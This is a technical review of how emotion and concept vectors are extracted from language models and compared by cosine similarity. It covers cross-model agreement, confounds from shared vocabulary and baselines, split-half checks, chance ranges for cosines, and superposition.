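In a further check, Hollowell split the 100 story topics in half, took the first model's vectors from one half and the second model's from the other, and found success rates of 87% to 92%. Word counts, with no language model or fitted map, reached 88% on the same split, even after single-word emotion names were removed. The stories for each emotion have a characteristic vocabulary whatever the topic, so two models could pass the test even if their vectors reflected only that vocabulary.

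Jeong compared twelve small models from different developers, with a base and an instruction-tuned version from each of six families. Jeong gave them all the same short passages, covering 21 categories (20 emotions and "neutral"). Among the instruction-tuned versions of five families, the rank correlation between similarity tables averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.74 (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) to 0.92 (Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1). The base and tuned versions of the same model correlated at 0.92 to 0.99. Jeong calls these five families mature and treats the sixth, Gemma-3 1B, separately, partly because of its unusual geometry. The claim that the map is universal therefore excludes Gemma-3 1B, the clearest exception.

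This study has no sampling reference like Hollowell's, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.83 and 1 comes from differences between models and how much from the error of using few texts. Jeong describes the correlations as unusually high even for repeated runs of one model, but reports no such runs.

Models with similar tables of cosine similarities between emotion directions can behave very differently. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B abandoned its correct answer in eight out of ten scenarios and Llama 3.2 3B in two out of ten, yet their tables correlated at 0.81. Jeong concludes that the behavioural difference arises elsewhere in the models. This is plausible, although there was little reason to expect the angles between emotion directions to affect how readily a model abandons a correct answer.

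### Changing the extraction recipe

The lowest figures in the literature come from the same study, where Jeong kept the model fixed and changed the extraction method. Jeong ran these tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using either prepared passages or stories the model wrote itself.

| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared passages or the model's own stories | 0.09 | 0.36 |
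| Eight settings for the model's own stories | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, with the model's own stories | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The eight settings include the number of prompts and stories, the length of the stories, whether the model samples each token or always takes the most likely one, the token and layer that supply the activation, and the baseline. Jeong changed all eight together, so the effect of each is unknown. Even so, the result shows that two papers can both describe their method as extraction from generated stories and produce unrelated maps of the same model.

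The two versions of the recipe may give different results because of how each collected its data, rather than because the model has two unrelated arrangements of emotions. One version used a single prompt and a single randomly sampled story per emotion, cut off at 100 tokens, and recorded the activation of the last token, so its table may largely reflect the words on which 20 stories happened to end. The other version used 50 stories per emotion, ten from each of five prompts, but the model always chose the most likely token. This normally produces the same story every time for a given prompt, in which case there were only five different stories per emotion.

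Another of Jeong's results suggests a large random component. In Mistral, the table from prepared passages correlated at 0.09 with the table from the model's own stories in 16-bit precision, but at 0.41 when the same recipe ran in 8-bit precision. It is not obvious why lower precision would make the two methods agree more. A split-half check would help. This means extracting each vector twice, from separate halves of the texts, and measuring the cosine between the results. If a recipe's two vectors for the same concept do not agree, its low agreement with another recipe is uninformative.

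Jeong's comparison of numerical precision needs a similar qualification, because it changed the texts as well as the model's numbers. Storing the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 rounds them more coarsely, which can change the most likely next token and so the rest of the story. When Hollowell ran Gemma 2 27B on identical texts in 16-bit and 32-bit precision, the two versions of each emotion vector had an average cosine of at least 0.99998. This comparison didn't include 8-bit precision, which is much coarser than 16-bit, but it indicates that ordinary rounding has little effect on the map when the texts are fixed.

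### A model that matches no other

The base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with each of the other eleven models in Jeong's study, including its own instruction-tuned version at 0.19. It also had the highest anisotropy of the twelve, 0.997. Jeong initially tried to correct for this by subtracting a constant based on the anisotropy from every entry in the model's table and dividing by the spread of the entries. But if $x$ and $y$ are the entries of two tables, then for any constants $a$ and $c$ and any positive $b$ and $d$,

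$$\operatorname{corr}\!\left(\frac{x-a}{b},\,\frac{y-c}{d}\right)=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x,y)/(bd)}{(\sigma_x/b)(\sigma_y/d)}=\operatorname{corr}(x,y)$$

The constants cancel, and the rank correlation does not change either, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number keeps the pairs in the same order. In the small example above, halving A's cosines and adding 0.5 gives 0.98, 0.5 and 0.36, with fear–anxiety still first and anxiety–joy still last. A correction can work only if it changes the vectors themselves or changes the table of cosines non-linearly.

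Jeong takes the narrow range of the eleven correlations as a sign that noise dominates the table, but the range is weak evidence for this. The mature models' tables resemble one another, so any further table, noisy or meaningful, would tend to correlate with all of them to a similar degree.

The spread of the cosines is more informative, with a standard deviation of 0.333 in Gemma-3 1B and 0.093 to 0.130 in the mature models. If the average cosine is near its minimum of −0.05, the 21 vectors, scaled to length 1, have a participation ratio (an effective number of dimensions) of about 6 in Gemma-3 1B and 15 to 17 in the others. A few strong directions apparently dominate the angles in Gemma-3 1B. Jeong mentions projecting such directions out, as Khan and colleagues did in small Qwen models, but did not try it, so the low correlations don't establish whether Gemma-3 1B organises emotions differently.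 Numerical error could also explain them, since the model's activations became undefined from about layer 12 in the 16-bit format that Jeong used. Hollowell had the same problem with that format in Gemma 2 27B and switched to a 16-bit format with a wider range.

### Why some figures are high and others low

Hollowell's six models belong to one family and were given the same 205,200 stories under the same procedure, and their cosine tables agree at 0.99. Jeong's mature models were also given identical passages under a fixed procedure, but they come from different families and agree at about 0.83. Agreement falls below 0.6 when the texts change along with other parts of the procedure, even within one model.

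Shared texts raise agreement in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose that the differences among the cosines in a table come partly from the concepts (a share $T$ of the variance), partly from peculiarities of the texts ($S$), and partly from the model and random error ($M$), and that these parts are independent. Two models that read the same texts then have an expected correlation of

$$\frac{T+S}{T+S+M}$$

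but if they read different texts, the correlation is only $T/(T+S+M)$. With invented shares of 50%, 33% and 17%, the first figure is 0.83 and the second is 0.50. Large numbers of texts shrink $S$, which is one reason to trust Hollowell's figures more than those from a few passages per emotion. However, all of Hollowell's stories have the same author, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its habits do not average out.

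No study has yet isolated $S$ by changing only the texts and comparing the full tables. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* used two sets of stories and concluded that the emotion space does not depend on them, because the pattern of agreement between layers was similar for both. This pattern is not enough to establish that, since two different maps could be stable across the same layers. Hollowell's split by topic comes closer to isolating $S$. The median cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.93 to 0.94 with stories on different topics, compared with 0.97 or more on the same stories.

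Coarser features of the map have persisted through larger changes. Choi and Weber also found their layout, which is related to valence and arousal, when they used Reddit comments and classifiers instead of model-written stories and averages. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3 70B, a much larger model than their first two. They had left out other Llama models and the Qwen models they tried because these named emotions too poorly. It is therefore reasonable to expect a valence axis and broad families of emotions in a new model, but not to expect a particular cosine or the exact order of the pairs to carry over between studies.

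### What agreement between models is evidence of

Jeong offers three explanations for the shared map. Learning to predict text may lead to this arrangement whatever the details of the model. The models may have inherited it from overlapping training data. Or it may reflect how human language, and English in particular, expresses emotion. The study cannot separate these explanations, because all of its stimuli are in English and its models probably learned from much of the same web text.

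The six Gemma 2 models are even less independent of one another. They have the same tokenizer and related training data, and the distilled models learned from the predictions of a larger one, so their agreement is closer to one result measured six times than to six independent results. The word-count result supports this interpretation, as does Hollowell's finding that rotations also match the models' emotion vectors when those vectors come only from the tables of starting vectors.

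Readers can rely on the agreement between models to judge whether a result from Claude is likely to apply to another model trained on similar text, even without knowing what causes the agreement. But it is much weaker evidence that any system trained to predict language will develop the same map. A stronger test would compare models trained on different languages or on text with little overlap. Hollowell proposes repeating the study in a second model family and testing at least one pair of models in each family on stories by two different authors, to show whether a mismatch comes from the models or the texts.

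## What a high cosine can come from besides shared meaning

The vectors for fear and anxiety could have a high cosine in every model, whoever wrote the stories, for reasons that have little to do with shared meaning. For example, the two sets of stories may use the same words, or the researchers may have subtracted the same noisy average from both vectors. Researchers can test each explanation because it predicts something that shared meaning does not.

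### Words that the texts share

A concept vector starts as an average over texts, and texts about similar concepts tend to use similar words. To see how much of Gemma 2 27B's map these shared words could explain, Hollowell rebuilt the 171 emotion vectors from the same 205,200 stories without running any layer of the model. Each token contributed only its fixed starting vector from the embedding table. The neutral components also came from starting vectors, and the rest of the method stayed the same.

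Apart from that projection, a vector built this way depends only on word counts and the embedding table. Let $p_i(w)$ be the share of token $w$ in the stories about emotion $i$, $\bar p(w)$ its average share over all the emotions, and $e(w)$ its starting vector. Then

$$v_i=\sum_w\big(p_i(w)-\bar p(w)\big)\,e(w)$$

The directions for two emotions have a high cosine if their stories overuse the same words, or words with similar input embeddings, such as "trembling" and "shaking", regardless of word order.

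| Measure | Embedding table | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, afraid–scared | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine, joyful–happy | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| Cosine, compassionate–empathetic | 0.954 | 0.965 |
| First component's correlation with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component's correlation with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Agreement with the cosines at layer 31 | 0.882 | 1 |

The last row compares whole tables of 14,535 cosines. The embedding-based table's agreement with layer 31 is 0.882, about the same as the average for tables from the model's first twelve layers (0.887). If we treat 0.882 as a correlation and square it, the embedding-based cosines account for about 78% of the variation among the cosines at layer 31.

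The layers add arousal, which is nearly absent from the embedding table, and draw some near-synonyms together, shrinking the angle between "afraid" and "scared" from 16 degrees to 9. In all six Gemma 2 models that Hollowell studied, the embedding-based vectors correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51 but with arousal at no more than 0.18. Without the projection, however, the correlation with valence was below 0.08 in the four smaller models, though still 0.38 in the two largest. Hollowell concludes that these models inherit their emotion geometry substantially from vocabulary and from the texts.

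Sofroniew and colleagues expected this, writing that a simple embedding model applied to their stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might uncover similar structure. The model learns its embedding table during training, so the structure in the table is still learned, but word2vec already had structure of this kind. If "model-internal organisation" means organisation that the layers build, the evidence for it is in arousal and in the roughly 22% of the variation that the embedding table does not predict.

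Near-synonyms may have a high cosine simply because the stories used to compute their directions are alike. The prompts for "afraid" and "scared" stories differ by one word, and the stories may contain neither word. If Claude wrote the same kind of story for both, any network, even one with random weights, would produce nearly identical average activations. Running the stories through an untrained copy of the model would show how much of each cosine comes from the texts rather than from training.

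In the study of mathematical concepts, Gangloff also built a second set of vectors without a language model. Gangloff represented each text as a list of weights for its words and word pairs, then used a standard method to compress the lists to 512 dimensions. These vectors reflected the distance between mathematical structures at least as well as the model's concept vectors did. After Gangloff removed the part of the model's results that word statistics could predict, the remainder no longer had any relation to distance.

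That is a severe result, but removing word statistics also removes any meaning that shows in the choice of words. Texts about rings and fields share vocabulary because rings and fields are related. The analysis therefore shows that the concept vectors had no measurable advantage over word counts on this task, but the model may still represent the relation. Nobody appears to have run the same regression on emotion vectors, though it would be easy to do with Hollowell's stories.

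There is better evidence that single emotion vectors respond to more than words. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a prompt in which a cheerful user reports having taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for more. The early layers showed no clear systematic difference, but in the late layers the larger dose raised the reading on the "terrified" vector. With static word vectors, swapping "1" for "8" would shift that reading by the same amount in any prompt of the same length, whatever its topic. Negation also had little effect in early layers, where "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar readings at the emotion word, but in late layers the reading for the negated version fell almost to zero. Both experiments test one vector at a time, so they don't show how much of the angle between two vectors comes from vocabulary.

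### Voices, faces and other shared material

Shared material is easier to see in speech than in stories, because a researcher knows exactly who is speaking. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) extracted emotion directions from Moshi, a full-duplex speech model (one that can listen and talk at once). Kuli used 800 clips per emotion, taken from ten people's recordings of angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral speech. Kuli fed each clip to Moshi as though it were Moshi's own speech, averaged the activations over the last few frames, and subtracted the neutral average.

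When Kuli built each direction from all ten speakers, some emotions looked very similar. Kuli then compared directions from five of the speakers with directions from the other five, and the cosines between different emotions fell by roughly a third. Kuli attributes this drop to speaker identity. But if every speaker contributed equally to every emotion, subtracting the neutral clips would already have removed their ordinary voices. The drop more likely comes from how these speakers change their voices when they act, such as a speaker who raises her pitch for both anger and surprise. The two halves also seem to have had separate neutral averages, so part of the drop may come from the baseline.

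The comparison across speakers also shows how well each emotion's direction matches itself. Angry had a cosine of 0.65 with angry from the other five speakers and 0.60 with surprise. Happy had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. So changing the speaker altered these directions almost as much as changing both the speaker and the emotion. Sad's cosine with itself, however, was 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

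It would be wrong to conclude that Moshi cannot tell anger from surprise. At the same layer, a linear classifier distinguished the two 88% of the time, for speakers whose recordings it had not been trained on. The directions are close because each contains a large component that angry, happy and surprised speech share and neutral speech lacks. When Kuli projected out the leading shared direction, the cosine between angry and happy went from 0.69 to −0.56. (With that component in place, steering towards anger or surprise more often produced happy-sounding speech.)

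In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the material much more. They extracted directions for six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) from seven sources: stories by three different language models, two collections of photographed faces, artificial portraits, and artificial scenes meant to evoke an emotion. Three models that accept both text and images processed every source. The baseline was the grand mean of the six emotions.

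The tables of similarities between emotions agreed at a median of 0.95 across models with the same source, and 0.66 across sources with the same model. Most of the largest changes came from one collection of faces, RAF-DB, where disgust lay closer to happiness and fear closer to anger. In the other sources, disgust was more often near anger and fear near surprise, pairs that people also tend to confuse in faces. Someone who used only RAF-DB would have found its different neighbours in all three models and reported those instead.

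We can use the two medians to estimate how much a source contributes. Suppose, as before, that the variation among the cosines has independent parts, here from the concepts ($T$), the source ($S$), the model ($M$) and random error ($E$), which add up to 1. Two models with the same source share $T$ and $S$, and two sources in the same model share $T$ and $M$, so

$$T+S=0.95,\qquad T+M=0.66$$

Since $M$ is at most 0.05, the source accounts for 29% to 34% of the variation. These figures are rough because six emotions give only 15 pairs and the medians mix changes of story with changes from text to images. They do not isolate the effect of using another author's stories.

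The vectors differed even more than the tables. Within one model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31. If the two vectors have a common part and source-specific parts, all at right angles, the common part makes up only 15 to 31% of their squared length. Xing and colleagues still found that the emotions keep some of their arrangement. They fitted a rotation from text to images on five emotions and used it to predict the sixth. For every image source except RAF-DB, the predicted vector had a cosine of 0.29 to 0.53 with the actual one, clearly better than chance in all 27 comparisons. For RAF-DB, the predictions were clearly better than chance in only four of nine comparisons.

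### Noise from a shared baseline

Subtracting the same noisy average from two vectors can give them a cosine of 0.5 even when neither contains any information about a concept.

Suppose that a researcher extracts "fear" and "anxiety" from two sets of $n$ texts that, by mistake, have nothing to do with either, and subtracts the average over $n$ neutral texts. All three averages estimate the same point and differ from it only by random errors $e_a$, $e_b$ and $e_0$. The errors are independent, and each has an expected squared length of $N$. The dot product of the two concept vectors is

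$$(e_a-e_0)\cdot(e_b-e_0)=e_a\cdot e_b-e_a\cdot e_0-e_0\cdot e_b+\lVert e_0\rVert^2$$

The first three terms on the right average zero because independent errors don't tend to align with or oppose each other. The last averages $N$. Each vector has an expected squared length of $2N$, with $N$ from its own error and $N$ from the baseline's, so the cosine is about $N/2N=0.5$. This estimate doesn't depend on how the errors are spread across the dimensions, but a single result will be close to 0.5 only if many dimensions contribute.

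If the neutral average comes from $n_0$ texts instead, the expected cosine becomes

$$\frac{n}{n+n_0}$$

If the concept directions contain only noise, subtracting the same baseline from each gives them an expected cosine of 0.91 when the baseline has a tenth as many texts as each concept, and 0.09 when it has ten times as many. Using the grand mean of equally large concept sets as the baseline removes this problem. The average cosine between noise directions is then negative, as it must be for vectors of equal length that sum to zero.

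Real concept vectors contain signal as well. If the true directions are at right angles and have length $\delta$, the shared error produces a cosine of

$$\frac{N}{\delta^2+2N}$$

This is 0.08 when $\delta^2$ is ten times $N$, and 0.33 when the two are equal. Small studies are most at risk of getting a high cosine from noise. For example, Jeong's story-writing runs with a neutral baseline gave average cosines of 0.36 and 0.44. If there were no more neutral stories than stories for each emotion, noise alone could have produced averages that high, so they are not evidence that the emotions share any content.

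A simple test is to give each concept its own neutral texts. The baseline errors are then independent, so they add zero to the dot product on average, while everything that emotional texts really have in common stays in the cosine. Another test is to shuffle the concept labels among the texts and extract the vectors again, which shows how much of the cosine the procedure produces by itself.

### Reading a cosine against a split-half check

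The cosine between angry and surprise was 0.60, nearly as high as the 0.65 between angry and itself. The 0.65 comes from a split-half check, which compared directions for angry computed from two halves of the data with different speakers. Because the concept was the same in both halves, 0.65 is a better upper reference point than 1.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, works out what to expect. Take a direction that is the difference between two averages over $n$ texts each, with a true length of $\delta$, and let $N$ again be the expected squared error of one average. Each half has $n/2$ texts per average, which doubles the squared error to $2N$, and a difference of two averages has twice that, $4N$. The errors in the two halves are independent, so only the signal contributes to the expected dot product:

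$$\cos\approx\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+4N}=\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\delta^2}{N}$$

Varshney tested the formula on the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless instructions in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. With 256 prompts of each kind, the two halves agreed at 0.979 to 0.994, depending on the layer, and the formula was never off by more than 0.0008. Since $\kappa$ grows in proportion to $n$, ten prompts of each kind would give only 0.64 to 0.86. A subtler contrast than harmful versus harmless would need more prompts to reach the same agreement.

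The check changed how Varshney read published results. Other researchers had reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of a model and its compressed copy, without giving the number of prompts. By one of Varshney's two extrapolations, two runs on the same uncompressed model would agree at least that well with 512 or more prompts of each kind. In Varshney's own experiment, rounding the model's weights to 4 bits produced a direction with a cosine of 0.965 to the original. The split-half value inside the rounded model was 0.980, so the direction had moved. Rounding to 8 bits gave a cosine of 0.9999, which is higher than any split-half value because both directions came from the same prompts and so had nearly the same errors.

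The reference point for two different concepts combines their split-half values. If the split-half cosine is $r_a$ for fear and $r_b$ for anxiety, and their errors are independent, the estimated directions would reach a cosine of only $\sqrt{r_a r_b}$ even if the true directions were identical. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies the same rule to whole tables of similarities. If one table has a repeatability of 0.80 and another 0.90, they cannot be expected to agree beyond 0.85. The study also found that two models' agreement rises by 0.035 when both receive the same sample of sentences, far less than the gap that Xing and colleagues found between whole sources.

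If the split-half value for surprise in Moshi is about the same as for angry, the cosine of 0.60 is 92% of the highest value we could expect. The cosine of 0.987 between afraid and scared in Gemma is hard to interpret without the split-half value for each. About nine in ten of Hollowell's predictions from one model to another, with stories on different topics, succeeded. This is indirect evidence that most of the 171 emotions can be distinguished from their neighbours, but it does not show whether any particular pair can be.

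How a researcher splits the data determines which confound the check can expose. Splitting Kuli's clips at random would have left every speaker in both halves, and each emotion's two vectors would have matched very well. Stories need a split by topic or author. The neutral baseline needs splitting too, because subtracting the same average from both halves gives their vectors shared noise. With as many neutral texts as concept texts, the two vectors would have a cosine of about 1/3 even if the concept had no effect. More data also raises a vector's agreement with itself, so a cosine between concepts computed from the full set should not be compared with a split-half value, whose vectors each come from half of it.

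*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) adds a second test to the split-half check. The study takes the difference between two contrast directions, one for false negatives and one for false positives. If both are estimates of the same direction, their difference is mostly error and should not sort new patients better than chance. The same test would work for fear and anxiety. If the difference between their vectors separates new fear stories from new anxiety stories, a cosine of 0.95 does not mean the model represents them as one concept.

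### Related concepts that are not alike

A high cosine that passes all these tests can still reflect a relation other than similarity. Coffee and cup, for example, are associated but not similar. Some early benchmarks for word embeddings gave high scores to pairs that were merely associated, so Hill, Reichart and Korhonen published SimLex-999 in 2015, for which people rated 999 word pairs on similarity alone. "Coast" and "shore" score high, while "clothes" and "closet" score low. Antonyms also score low, although they appear in much the same sentences.

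Two emotion vectors can have a high cosine because the emotions often occur in the same stories. A story about guilt often contains someone who is hurt, and a story about compassion contains someone who suffers. If the model represents both characters' emotions, averaging over the whole story mixes them and moves the "guilty" vector closer to the "hurt" vector. A researcher could check for this by having readers list every emotion in each story, then rebuilding the vectors from stories that contain only one emotion.

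Antonyms are less of a problem for emotion vectors than for word embeddings, because happy and sad stories contain different events and so different words. This may be why even the vectors from Gemma's embedding table followed valence to some extent. Other opposites may be harder to separate. Texts about hot and cold are all about temperature, so if the baseline is texts on unrelated subjects, the vectors could easily reflect that shared subject more than the difference between hot and cold.

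SimLex-999 suggests a way to test whether the cosines reflect how similar two emotions are or how often they occur together. People would rate pairs of emotions on both, and researchers would see which ratings predict the cosines better. Grief and love would be an informative pair, since they often occur together and few people would call them similar.

### What co-activation on other text rules out

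One reply to all these worries is that Hollowell found a correlation of 0.907 between the cosines and the vectors' co-activation on text from outside the stories. Removing each document's average, to exclude differences in topic between documents, lowered the correlation only to 0.895. Leaving out every token on which any emotion had an extreme reading gave 0.894.

The agreement between the two tables rules out one kind of artefact, a high cosine that comes from a habit of Claude's fiction that is absent from other text. Suppose the vectors for fear and anxiety share a component of length 2 that comes from such a habit, and each also has its own component of length 1, with all three components at right angles. The cosine between the vectors is then 0.8. If other text never varies along the shared component, and varies equally and independently along the other two, the correlation between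 the readings on that text is 0. If most of the high cosines in Gemma had come from such habits, the two tables should have disagreed much more.

But part of the agreement follows from the mathematics, whatever the vectors stand for. To see how much, rotate the whole set of emotion vectors at random. The new vectors have the same cosines and no connection with emotion. If $\Sigma$ is again the covariance matrix of the activations, $d$ the number of dimensions and $Q$ the random rotation, the expected covariance between the readings of two rotated vectors is

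$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Qa)^\top\Sigma\,(Qb)\big]=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{d}\;a\cdot b$$

On average, then, readings on meaningless directions also vary together in proportion to the directions' cosines. How closely a single random set follows this average depends on the model. If the activations vary about equally in many directions, the correlation with the cosines will be close to 1, and 0.907 would be unremarkable. If a few directions dominate, the correlation for a random set could be much lower, and 0.907 would be informative. Hollowell's test does not compare the emotion vectors with random directions. That comparison would require running the documents through the model again, because Hollowell stored only the readings on the emotion vectors, not the activations.

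The choice of text also matters. The test used only the 723 documents, out of 47,274, in which some emotion vector had reached its highest readings. In these documents, vectors sometimes peak together on tokens that have little to do with emotion. Eight of the ten vectors in a joy group had their highest reading on the same token, a digit in a tag that replaced a person's name. Sixteen fear vectors shared most of their top passages, many of which described bodily signs such as a racing heart. One would expect this kind of co-activation if the high cosines came from a common vocabulary.

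The remaining disagreement between the two tables is mostly among unpleasant, low-arousal near-synonyms, which rise and fall together less than expected from their high cosines. Hollowell attributes this to the tendency of such emotions to occur one at a time in ordinary text. Similarity and relatedness differ again here, but in reverse, because words that can replace one another need not appear together.

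Prompts like the one about Tylenol could also separate meaning from vocabulary for pairs of emotions. A researcher would change only a number or a "not" in each of many prompts and record whether the readings for fear and anxiety change together. If they change together about as much as expected from the cosine, shared vocabulary would be a poor explanation for the angle between the two directions.

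## What a cosine near zero does and does not show

In the four-emotion example, the cosine between anxiety and sadness was 0.80 when the baseline was neutral text and 0.08 when it was the grand mean, so the choice of baseline alone can produce a near-zero cosine. Even with a fixed baseline, a cosine of 0.08 between two concept vectors in Gemma 2 27B does not by itself show that the two concepts are unrelated in the model. That inference also depends on what cosine two unrelated directions would have and on how well each vector represents its concept.

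### The cosines of random directions

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other. That direction has length 1, so the squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and average $1/d$ each. The cosine therefore has a variance of $1/d$. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this reasoning to a 384-dimensional embedding space, where the standard deviation is 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees on either side of a right angle.

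In the 4,608 dimensions of Gemma 2 27B, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.015, so a cosine of 0.08 is 5.4 standard deviations from 0. Only about one random pair in 18 million would have a cosine that far from 0. Among the 14,535 pairs formed by 171 random directions, the largest cosine would usually be about 0.06.

Yet a cosine of 0.08 is a weak alignment. The angle is 85 degrees, and each vector accounts for only 0.6% of the other's squared length (the square of the cosine), against 97% for "afraid" and "scared". A cosine can be far from chance and still be small, so a report should give both its size and its distance from chance. Xing and colleagues did this when they tested whether two sets of six emotion vectors matched. They shuffled the emotion names 500 times to get a chance range, and reported each cosine with its distance from that range.

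### Activations use fewer dimensions than they have

The $1/\sqrt d$ rule assumes that a direction is equally likely to point anywhere. Concept vectors come from averages of activations, which vary much more along some axes than along others. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the activations along their $i$-th principal component. If two independent random vectors have these variances and mean 0, their dot product has a variance of $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, and each has an expected squared length of $\sum_i\lambda_i$. The standard deviation of their cosine is then roughly

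$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i\lambda_i}=\frac{1}{\sqrt D},\qquad D=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $D$ is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions. It takes the place of $d$, and it can be far smaller.

| Effective dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Range of 95% of random cosines | 0.08 in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
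| 4,608 | 0.015 | ±0.03 | 5.4 |
| 768 | 0.036 | ±0.07 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 0.20 | ±0.39 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.35 | ±0.67 | 0.2 |

Many published estimates are nearer the bottom of this table than the top. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small models with 768 dimensions and found about 25 effective dimensions in the layers before an answer forms. Oskin warns that angles near 90 degrees are easy to over-read without a matched comparison. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), 30 principal components accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance in six models with about 5,000 dimensions. If 30 components account for a share $s$ of the variance, $D$ cannot exceed $30/s^2$. The standard deviation of a chance cosine is therefore at least 0.07 when the share is 40% and at least 0.16 when it is 90%.

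$D$ varies greatly between models, however. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components are enough to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with a few enormous activations, such as Qwen 2.5 1.5B, while other models need hundreds. $D$ also depends on the texts used. When each text supplies one activation, $D$ cannot exceed the number of texts minus one. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, the part of the activation closest to the predicted token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, regardless of the model's width.

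*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured the two chance ranges in Qwen3-14B by comparing random directions with an extracted direction for anti-sycophancy, which means not deferring to a user's mistaken opinion. When the random directions came from the whole space, the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014, as expected from the model's width. When they were random mixtures of the eight largest principal components, the standard deviation was 0.338, and 8% of the cosines were at least 0.5. If the anti-sycophancy direction had lain entirely within those eight components, the standard deviation would have been about $1/\sqrt8=0.354$. The slightly lower measured value implies that roughly nine tenths of the direction's squared length lay within them.

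Studies that use the model's full width to calculate the range expected by chance may therefore count too many cosines as significant. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) treats any cosine beyond ±0.05 as more than three standard deviations from chance. This is true for 4,096 dimensions but not for the narrowest model in the study, which has 2,560. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of about ±0.03.

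For emotions, a simpler method is to compare a pair's cosine with the others in the table. Hollowell found a participation ratio of 8.4 for the 171 vectors of the 27-billion-parameter base model. If the vectors have similar lengths, this implies a typical cosine magnitude (the root mean square over all pairs) of about 0.34. A pair with a cosine of 0.08 would be among the less aligned pairs in that table, even though 0.08 is far outside the range for random directions in 4,608 dimensions.

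### A chance range from shuffled labels

The effective dimension gives only a rough range. Researchers can measure the range for their own procedure as follows:

1. Pool the texts and reassign the concept labels at random, keeping the number of texts per concept and the balance of topics.
2. Repeat the whole extraction, including the baseline and any projection, and record the cosine for the pair.
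3. Do this 1,000 times or more, and see where the real cosine falls among the shuffled ones.

Making the shuffled tables needs no further runs of the model if the average activation for each text has been saved. To look for unusual pairs anywhere in a table of 14,535 cosines, the researcher should record the largest absolute cosine from each shuffled table and compare the absolute values of the real cosines with those maxima.

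The shuffled cosines can centre on a value other than 0. With three concepts and the grand mean as baseline, they centre on about −0.5, so a cosine of 0 would indicate that two concepts are relatively similar.

Using more texts does not narrow the range of cosines found after shuffling. A shuffled concept vector contains only sampling error, and using four times as many texts halves the length of these vectors without changing the angles between them. A cosine of 0.08 can lie well inside the shuffled range and still be reliably above 0, because the unshuffled vectors are mostly signal. To measure how precise a particular cosine is, researchers should resample each concept's texts with replacement, as Hollowell did to measure sampling error in whole tables.

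Shuffled vectors are also poor substitutes for unrelated directions. Luo and colleagues computed an anti-sycophancy direction by averaging the differences between the activations for 128 pairs of answers. For one comparison, they randomly reversed the signs of some of the differences and averaged again. A quarter of the resulting vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original direction. About 37% of the squared length of the individual differences lay along that direction, and reversing a difference leaves it on the same line. The standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58, and it was at least 0.44 in all 21 sets of activations they examined, which came from two related series of Qwen models.

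### Why right angles are common

Nearly perpendicular directions are to be expected when many concepts share a space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on features that were seldom present, and the networks came to store more features than they had dimensions. They called this superposition. Its cost is interference. If an activation is a sum of directions $v_k$ in amounts $\alpha_k$, its reading along one direction $v_j$ is

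$$\alpha_j+\sum_{k\neq j}\alpha_k\,(v_k\cdot v_j)$$

so a reading for fear also contains a part of every other concept in the text, in proportion to that concept's cosine with fear. Small cosines keep this error small.

A result known as the Welch bound, which Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use in their analysis, limits how small the cosines can be. It implies that $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ larger than $d$, have an average squared cosine of at least

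$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}$$

Miller and colleagues worked with 65,536 features in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. For that many features and dimensions, the root mean square of the cosines cannot be below 0.0205. Random directions give 0.0208, which is within 2% of that minimum. A cosine near 0 therefore does not require a mechanism that keeps two concepts apart, and may mean only that nothing in training pulled them together.

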